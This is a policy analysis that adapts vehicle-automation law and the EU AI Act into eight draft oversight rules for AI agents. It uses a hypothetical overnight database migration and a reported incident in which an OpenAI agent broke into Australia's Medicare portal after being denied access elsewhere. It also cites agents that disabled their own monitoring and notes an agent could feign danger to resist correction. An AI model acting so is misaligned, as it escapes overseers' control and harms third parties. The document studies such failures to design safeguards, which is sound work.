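Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still be built to ask before each step. Their proposal that an independent body certify the level is useful, but their roles describe only how involved the user is, whereas SAE's levels specify who performs the fallback. Certifying the shop's agent as Level 4 would therefore not settle what it should do at two in the morning.

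### Is existing liability law enough?

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks negligence and product liability, with some adjustments, can cover AI agents without a new regime. He would place most of the liability on developers because they can usually reduce the risks at the lowest cost, but he would hold users liable when they understand a tool's limits and rely on it anyway. He would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable without proof of fault.

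He takes his approach to uncertain causes from medical malpractice law. When nobody can tell whether proper care would have prevented the harm, the victim receives a share of the damages equal to the probability that it would have. If the shop's lost orders cost a customer €100,000, and a prompt supervisor would have had a 40% chance of saving them, the customer would get €40,000.

This is a good answer to who pays, and it avoids a special statute for every new technology. It is less convincing on who must notice a problem and who must act on it. Germany kept its ordinary liability rules for driverless cars but still required the cars to be able to stop themselves, because damages are paid only after an injury. Herbosch could reply that developers will build in a fallback anyway to avoid paying damages. That depends on victims being likely to win, and he accepts that they struggle to prove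 negligence when a complex system is involved. He also limits his conclusion to present-day agents and accepts that rapid progress may call for more.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 largely leaves cars to vehicle approval law. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess credit or run critical infrastructure. These rules would not normally cover the shop's database agent.

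Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, resist trusting it too readily, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

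The Act's reference to a safe state is the part closest to vehicle law. Suppose an agent has rejected 300 of 500 job applicants when the supervisor presses the stop button. Halting protects the other 200, but it doesn't help the 300 if their rejections have already gone out. A provider that took "safe state" seriously might have the agent hold all its letters until it has assessed every applicant. But the Act does not define the term, so a provider could argue that switching the agent off is enough.

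Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend as absolute, while most of the others are duties of care. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer that repurposes somebody else's system for a high-risk use also takes on the provider's duties.

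If the assigned supervisor falls asleep, the deployer may have broken its duty to arrange proper oversight, but the Act does not expressly require the system to detect the lapse or respond to it. A person has to press the button, and the duty to suspend applies only once someone suspects a risk. Article 15 comes closest to a fallback rule, but it mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as one way to make a system robust and does not require them.

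| Question | EU AI Act | Vehicle law |
|---|---|---|
| What must the system do if it loses its supervisor? | No express rule | Germany: a Level 4 car must stop itself if the radio link breaks |
| How long must it wait for an answer? | No figure | UN Regulation 157: normally at least ten seconds before it starts to stop |
| What is a safe state? | No definition | Germany: a standstill in the safest possible place, with hazard lights on |
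| Must it refuse a dangerous instruction? | No express rule | Germany: yes |
| Is the supervisor to blame for what the system did before the handover? | Left to other law | Britain: generally not, once the immunity is in force |

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that received the Council's final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 for the rest, which are mainly built into regulated products (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The amendments did not change the oversight duties. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels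 only gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

The Act is vague because the same article has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and water supply, and no single waiting time or safe state would suit all of them. It leaves such detail largely to technical standards, and a provider that follows the official ones will be presumed to comply. International standards bodies have already started on the subject, and Sharma and Pursiainen describe a 2024 ISO specification on handing over control and reacting to uncertainty. Vehicle regulators could be specific because they were writing for one kind of machine, so standards for agents will probably have to be written separately for each use.

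## Provisions that could serve as templates for AI agents

Vehicle regulators have already written provisions for a supervisor who is absent, slow or mistaken, and a legislator could reword at least eight of them for a standard on agents that change databases. The draft rules below are suggestions that nobody has enacted. The drafts on protecting users and on naming a responsible organisation build on proposals by Interface, and the draft on approved tasks builds on Tan. The other five are inferences from German and Californian vehicle law.

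### The half-copied database

The online shop's agent started at midnight with 100,000 customer records to copy. At 2 a.m., when it had copied 50,000, it met the 4,000 it didn't recognise and had to choose what to do. Its approver, the employee who must agree to anything outside its instructions, wouldn't see its message until eight.

Suppose the shop receives 50 orders an hour, every customer is equally likely to order, and an order fails if the customer's record has not reached the new database.

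| What the agent does at 2 a.m. | Orders that fail by 8 a.m. | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | About 150 | The damage grows until somebody wakes up |
| Undoes the work and returns to the old database | None, if the return works | The 100 orders since midnight exist only in the new database |
| Sets the 4,000 records aside, copies the rest and then stops | About 33 | If the agent has misread the other records too, it spreads the error |

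If the agent stops, half the customers are missing from the new database, so half of the next 300 orders fail. If it continues at 25,000 records an hour, it copies the other 46,000 records in about an hour and 50 minutes. Roughly 25 orders fail during that time, as the share of missing customers falls from 50% to 4%. Another eight fail before the approver wakes up.

An agent that stops immediately can seem cautious while creating a hazard, like a car that halts in a live lane. The work it leaves unfinished continues to affect customers.

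Undoing the work gets harder with every order. At six minutes past midnight, the agent would have had to move five orders back to the old database, but by two it has to move 100. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual model by an IBM architect, would let agents act alone only with explicit authorisation, continuous auditing and a way to reverse each act. That is a good principle, but an act that is easy to reverse at midnight may be very hard to reverse two hours later.

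Continuing to a safe point is the best choice if only the 4,000 records are unusual. But if they are a sign that the agent has misunderstood all the records, continuing would damage another 46,000. The agent would have difficulty telling which is true, and nobody is available to ask.

Before midnight, somebody therefore has to define the safe state for each stage of the work. Doing so might also reveal a better plan, in which the shop keeps taking orders in the old database until the agent has copied and checked everything, and only then switches over. The agent would have to recopy any records that changed overnight, but it could stop at any time before the switch without causing orders to fail. A car similarly waits to enter a railway crossing until there is room on the far side.

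### Stopping at the edge of the approved task

This provision keeps an agent from extending its own job when its instructions run out.

> Before a task starts, the deployer must list the systems and data the agent may use and the actions it may take, and name a safe state for each stage. An agent that reaches a limit must go to the safe state for that stage and wait.

The idea of a limit comes from Tan, who compares a car's operational design domain to a region where an AI has full authority to revise software, with no such authority outside it. The duty to name a safe state for each stage is inferred from the German rule that a car must stop in the safest possible place.

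The list has to cover means as well as goals. Reed and colleagues point out that the user of an agent sets the goal while the agent chooses how to reach it. If the list covered only goals, a deployer could write "any action needed to complete the move" and formally comply without setting any limit.

An inspector could give an agent a set of test tasks with 100 planted cases that fall outside its instructions, then count how often it stops and how many more changes it makes before stopping. The inspector would have to repeat the test periodically, because an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions.

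The rule fails when the agent doesn't recognise that it has reached the edge. An ordinary program that rejects any record whose format is not on the list would catch the 4,000, but it would miss a date written as 03/04 that means 3 April in one branch of the company and 4 March in another. Because the format is correct, the agent copies the date and continues.

### Stopping when the link to the supervisor fails

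German law requires a driverless car to stop if its radio link breaks. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require them to stop when nobody can interrupt them.

> An agent must not treat silence as approval. If it loses contact with its monitor, or its approver does not answer within the agreed time, the agent must go to the safe state.

The draft covers both a broken connection and a person who does not respond. In the shop's case, the connection works but the person is asleep, so a rule that covered only broken connections would not apply.

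This is the easiest of the eight drafts to test. The inspector cuts the connection at random moments and times how long the agent takes to reach the safe state. In a separate test, the inspector leaves messages unanswered.

A deployer could enforce the rule without relying on the agent. In Goujon's model, a separate component verifies an authorisation before each act. If every authorisation expired after ten minutes unless the monitor renewed it, an agent that ignored the rule would still lose its access. The expiry would need an exception for the steps that lead to the safe state, because an agent that lost all access at 2 a.m. would leave the database in an unsafe state.

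The agent must also be unable to cut the link. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. A stopping rule won't work if the agent can change the program that checks the connection, so that program has to run under an account the agent can't access.

Another weakness is that if one service monitors thousands of agents and fails for an hour, the agents all stop at once, as a fleet of cars might when a mobile network fails. This does a lot of damage unless their safe states are well chosen.

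### Asking early, with options and data

A driverless car in Germany sends its technical supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and data about the scene. An AI agent can usually do better because, unlike a car, it can look through most of its task before it starts.

> Before its first irreversible step, an agent must check the whole task for cases that its instructions do not cover. Each time it asks for approval, it must give the approver the original data, the available options, the deadline and what will happen if nobody answers.

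If the shop's agent had scanned the format of all 100,000 records at four in the afternoon, it would have found the 4,000 while the approver was at her desk. She could have looked at a few, recognised an old loyalty scheme and told the agent how to convert them, which would have prevented the problem at two in the morning.

A regulator could measure what share of an AI agent's requests for human help arrive before the first irreversible step, and how much time they leave before the deadline. California DMV already asks robotaxi companies to describe the conditions that trigger a request for remote assistance. The same disclosure from AI agent providers would let a regulator see which situations a provider expects its agent to refer to a person, and which it leaves out.

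The quality of the requests is harder to judge. An agent that favours one option may describe it more attractively than the others, so the draft requires the original data as well as a summary. If an agent asks too often, the approver will probably stop reading its requests carefully. Reed and colleagues warn that people who receive an AI's recommendations may eventually stop using their own judgement and approve everything.

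Some problems appear only during the work, for example when a customer changes an address while the agent is copying it, so the rule reduces questions at night but can't eliminate them.

### Refusing a dangerous order

This provision would make the agent, like a German driverless car, a second check on its supervisor in case the supervisor is careless or someone has stolen their password.

> An agent must refuse an instruction that it can recognise as likely to injure people. It must have a second person's consent before it destroys data that nobody can restore. It must always obey an instruction to go to the safe state.

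Suppose the approver wakes at 2:10, reads half of the message and replies "just delete the odd ones". Under the draft, the agent would check whether the 4,000 records were backed up. If they weren't, it would ask a second employee and go to the safe state while it waited.

The draft is more lenient than German vehicle law, which gives the supervisor no way to overrule the car. An absolute refusal makes sense when the car might hit a cyclist, but a company has many good reasons to permanently delete its own data, and privacy law sometimes requires it. Requiring a second person's consent catches most mistakes without giving the agent the final decision over its owner's property.

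Testers would need to measure both how often the agent carries out a dangerous order and how often it refuses a harmless one, because an agent that refused every order would do perfectly on the first measure and still be useless.

The rule transfers poorly to AI agents because they often can't tell who will be hurt. If the shop sells medicines and one of the 4,000 records contains a customer's allergy, deleting it could injure somebody, but the agent may not recognize the allergy in an unfamiliar format. An agent could also use the rule as a pretext for resisting correction, by classing its own interruption as dangerous. The last sentence of the draft is meant to prevent this.

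### Certifying approvers for each type of request

California requires robotaxi companies to train and certify each remote assistant for particular types of request. A similar rule for AI agents would leave each type of decision to people who have shown they can make it.

> A deployer may send a request only to a person who has passed a test on that type of request within the past year.

The question about the 4,000 records has two parts. Somebody in customer service may know what the records mean, but deciding whether to stop, undo or finish takes a database administrator. A shop that sent both parts to the customer service manager would get only a guess on the second.

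The test should include proposals that look reasonable but are wrong, since an approver who agrees to everything would pass a test containing only good proposals. A regulator could then compare the pass rates with the logs, which record who answered each live request and whether that person held the certificate.

Types of request are easy to list for a robotaxi or an agent that only moves databases, but the list would never be complete for a general assistant that books flights and edits contracts. Many small firms also have only one person who could answer requests, and they would be certifying themselves. The rule is therefore best limited to companies that run agents at large scale or in dangerous work.

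### Enough approvers at the busiest hour

This provision would keep agents from asking more questions than people can answer, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

> A company whose agents depend on human answers must show in a rehearsal that it can answer on time during its busiest foreseeable hour. It must not start new tasks while requests are overdue.

A contractor might use 200 AI agents to move databases for different shops each night, with two human approvers who each take ten minutes per request and so can answer 12 an hour. On most nights about 20 requests arrive, which leaves plenty of time. But if a software supplier changed its file format, all 200 agents would send requests, and the last shop would wait nearly 17 hours for an answer.

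If the agents' 200 questions really are identical, one answer can settle them all in ten minutes, which isn't possible for cars at different junctions. But a wrong answer would then damage all 200 databases, so a second approver should check any answer that applies to many tasks.

As with robotaxis, the regulator should measure the longest wait in the worst hour. The California DMV's rules are a useful model for the rehearsal because they require a company's safety case to explain how the company tests its incident response plans, for instance through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises.

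A company can start another thousand agents in minutes but can't train another ten approvers that quickly, so a rehearsal may be out of date within a week. An attacker could also cause a surge. Tan warns that somebody could craft a workload to set off the detector that signals when a system has reached its limits. Where the safe state can safely last until morning, a long wait may do no harm, and the staffing rule would then add cost for little benefit.

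### Protecting the user who was told not to watch

A provider could advertise an agent that works while its owner sleeps, then blame the owner for not supervising it. British vehicle law will prevent the equivalent for cars by protecting the user-in-charge from such blame until the time to respond to a takeover request has ended.

> If the provider has told a user not to watch an agent, the user is not responsible for what the agent does within its approved task until the agent has asked for help and the time to respond has run out.

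The draft follows Interface, which suggests that prompts or override features could serve as handoff points for agents. Responsibility would return to the user at those points only if the user was both able and required to intervene.

In the shop's case, responsibility for the failed orders depends on what the provider said about questions sent overnight. If its instructions said they could wait until morning, neither the shop nor its approver did anything wrong by leaving the message unread, and the provider should bear the cost of the orders. If the shop had agreed to keep somebody on call, that protection would last only until the response time ran out. In either case, the shop would still have to deal with its own customers first.

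Regulators would mostly examine documents here. They could compare the provider's advertising with its instructions, ask a sample of users what they thought they had to do, and check the logs to see whether the response times were realistic.

Providers could easily avoid the rule by adding a contract term telling the user to monitor the agent at all times. Tan gives a good reason to ignore such terms. In his reading of the car industry, the worst arrangement is the middle one, where the system works well enough that people trust it, their attention fades, and they then have to take over at the hardest moment. The law would have to consider how people can realistically use the product, and courts would disagree about that as long as nobody authorises agents in advance.

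### One organisation that records and reports

With this provision, an injured person or a regulator would know whom to approach.

> Each agent must have one named organisation that answers for it. The organisation must record every request, answer, refusal and intervention, and review the records every week. It must notify the regulator and those affected of any break-in or serious harm within 72 hours of when it found out or should have found out.

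The records come from Interface's proposals, which also include "agent IDs" that would let outsiders trace an agent. The 72 hours come from California's rule on notices of noncompliance, and the weekly review is an inference from the events of 2026.

When an AI rewrites part of a system, Tan would require an auditable file recording the change, the reason for it, the tests it passed and the fallback that remains available. If the shop's agent kept such a file for each stage, an administrator arriving at eight could see within minutes where to resume.

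Three figures would show whether the rule works: the time from an incident to its discovery, the time from discovery to the report, and the share of incidents that outsiders noticed first.

Its main weakness is that the named organisation may not know enough about the model. The provider might know that its model sometimes guesses when given an unfamiliar format, while the shop might not. Reed and colleagues would keep the user's organisation primarily responsible in regulated industries, but would also regulate suppliers according to how much they know and control. The named organisation should at least have a legal right to see the supplier's list of known failures.

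### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the incident allows a rough test of the drafts. The timeline comes from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at one government institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that, according to the Australian government, the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had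 reached patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been informed | 92 |

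The rule on approved tasks would have helped most. The agent had just failed to get into one body's private data, and a refusal of access is about as clear a sign as software can get that it has reached the limit of its approved tasks. If OpenAI had run a separate program that halted the agent after such an attempt, the agent would not have reached Medicare. Stopping would also have been a simple safe state, because an unfinished research summary harms nobody.

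Most of the other drafts would have made no difference. Nobody ordered the agent to break in, so it had no dangerous order to refuse. It does not appear to have asked anyone for permission, so the number and training of approvers would not have mattered. A rule about lost links would have worked only if somebody had been supervising the agent. OpenAI found the breach weeks later, in a review of a vast number of past runs, which suggests that nobody was watching closely at the time.

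The reporting rule would have shortened the delay, which Australia's prime minister called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). With a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email but still 57 days after the breach. Most of the delay came before OpenAI documented anything, so the draft also requires a weekly review and counts the deadline from when the company should have known. A company with billions of runs to check would need software to do most of that review. It would also object that some incidents are very hard to find, a defence that the words "should have" allow.

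Legislators should write the rule to cover agents that are not on sale, because a law limited to commercial agents would have missed the one in this case. Governments also need a staffed contact point for such warnings, much as California's robotaxi companies need a staffed telephone line for the fire brigade. OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip inbox, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Another eight days passed before the Prime Minister's office knew, and OpenAI can't be blamed for all of that delay.

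### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has instead drafted rules for how its models behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, starts from the principle that humans must retain meaningful control over AI. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, it bars the company's models from trying to evade human oversight. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that it also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

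*微软 AI 行为准则* (杨, 2026) reports that the draft also forbids models to widen their own tasks, and that Microsoft says it would give up some capability or autonomy to keep control. Some limits, such as those on weapons of mass harm and child safety, would bind the model whatever the user or the deploying company wanted. These limits resemble the German car's ability to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, though they cover far graver things than a careless order to delete 4,000 records.

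*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes the closest match to vehicle law, a requirement that a model fail a task rather than work around the rules. The Medicare agent should have followed this rule, reporting that it could not get the data and leaving the summary incomplete.

The same rule correctly forbids the shop's agent to guess at the 4,000 records, but it doesn't specify how the agent should fail. Failing the task at 2 a.m. could leave the database split and lose 150 orders. California's definition of a minimal risk condition has a similar gap because it doesn't specify where to stop. Microsoft could fix its rule by adding that a model should fail in the way the deployer has defined for that stage of the work.

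A code for models also differs from a rule for companies in who can enforce it. Microsoft wrote the draft and had not used it in training at the time of publication. It plans a revised version by the end of 2026 to guide its models from 2027. A customer or regulator has no obvious remedy if the training doesn't work. Microsoft seems to accept that a code is not enough. Its policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, layered safeguards to preserve human control, and better preparation for when safeguards fail. A trained habit of stopping would work well alongside an outside program that forces a stop, because the habit may catch cases nobody listed and the program still works if the training fails.

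### Which templates transfer best

The provisions below are ranked by how much of each carries over from cars to AI agents, not by how much good each would do if it worked perfectly.

| Rank | Template | Origin of the draft | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One organisation records and reports | Interface; the deadline and review are inferences | Needs no judgement from the agent, and software is easy to log |
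| 2 | Stop when the link fails | Inference from German law | An outside program can enforce it and an inspector can test it |
| 3 | Ask early, with options and data | Inference from German law | Agents can often inspect the whole task in advance |
| 4 | Stop at the edge of the approved task | Tan; the safe state for each stage is an inference | Works for narrow jobs, but general assistants have no clear edge |
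| 5 | Enough approvers at peak demand | Inference from Californian law and the blackout | Useful for large operators, unnecessary where agents can safely wait |
| 6 | Certify approvers by type of request | Inference from Californian law | Requests to general agents are too varied to list |
| 7 | Refuse a dangerous order | Inference from German law | Agents often can't detect who would be hurt |
| 8 | Protect the user told not to watch | Interface | Depends on an authorisation scheme that does not exist |

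The fourth-place ranking is the most debatable. Stopping at the edge would have prevented the Medicare breach, while the reporting rule would only have revealed it sooner, and the link rule can't work unless somebody has defined a safe state. A regulator could reasonably split the fourth-place draft in two. The duty to define a safe state for each stage suits almost any planned task and should rank near the top. The draft ranks lower because recognising the edge depends on the agent or on a list written in advance.

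The refusal rule ranks low now but may move up, because better models will probably recognise more of the harm an order would cause. The protection for users will stay at the bottom, however capable models become, until a government decides which agents people may safely leave unsupervised.

Australia may be the first country to face these choices after an incident of its own. Information Age reports that the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for the AI safety law the government wants to introduce in 2027. Such a law could require named organisations and prompt reports from the start, because neither requires solving the harder problem of whether an agent can detect its own limits.
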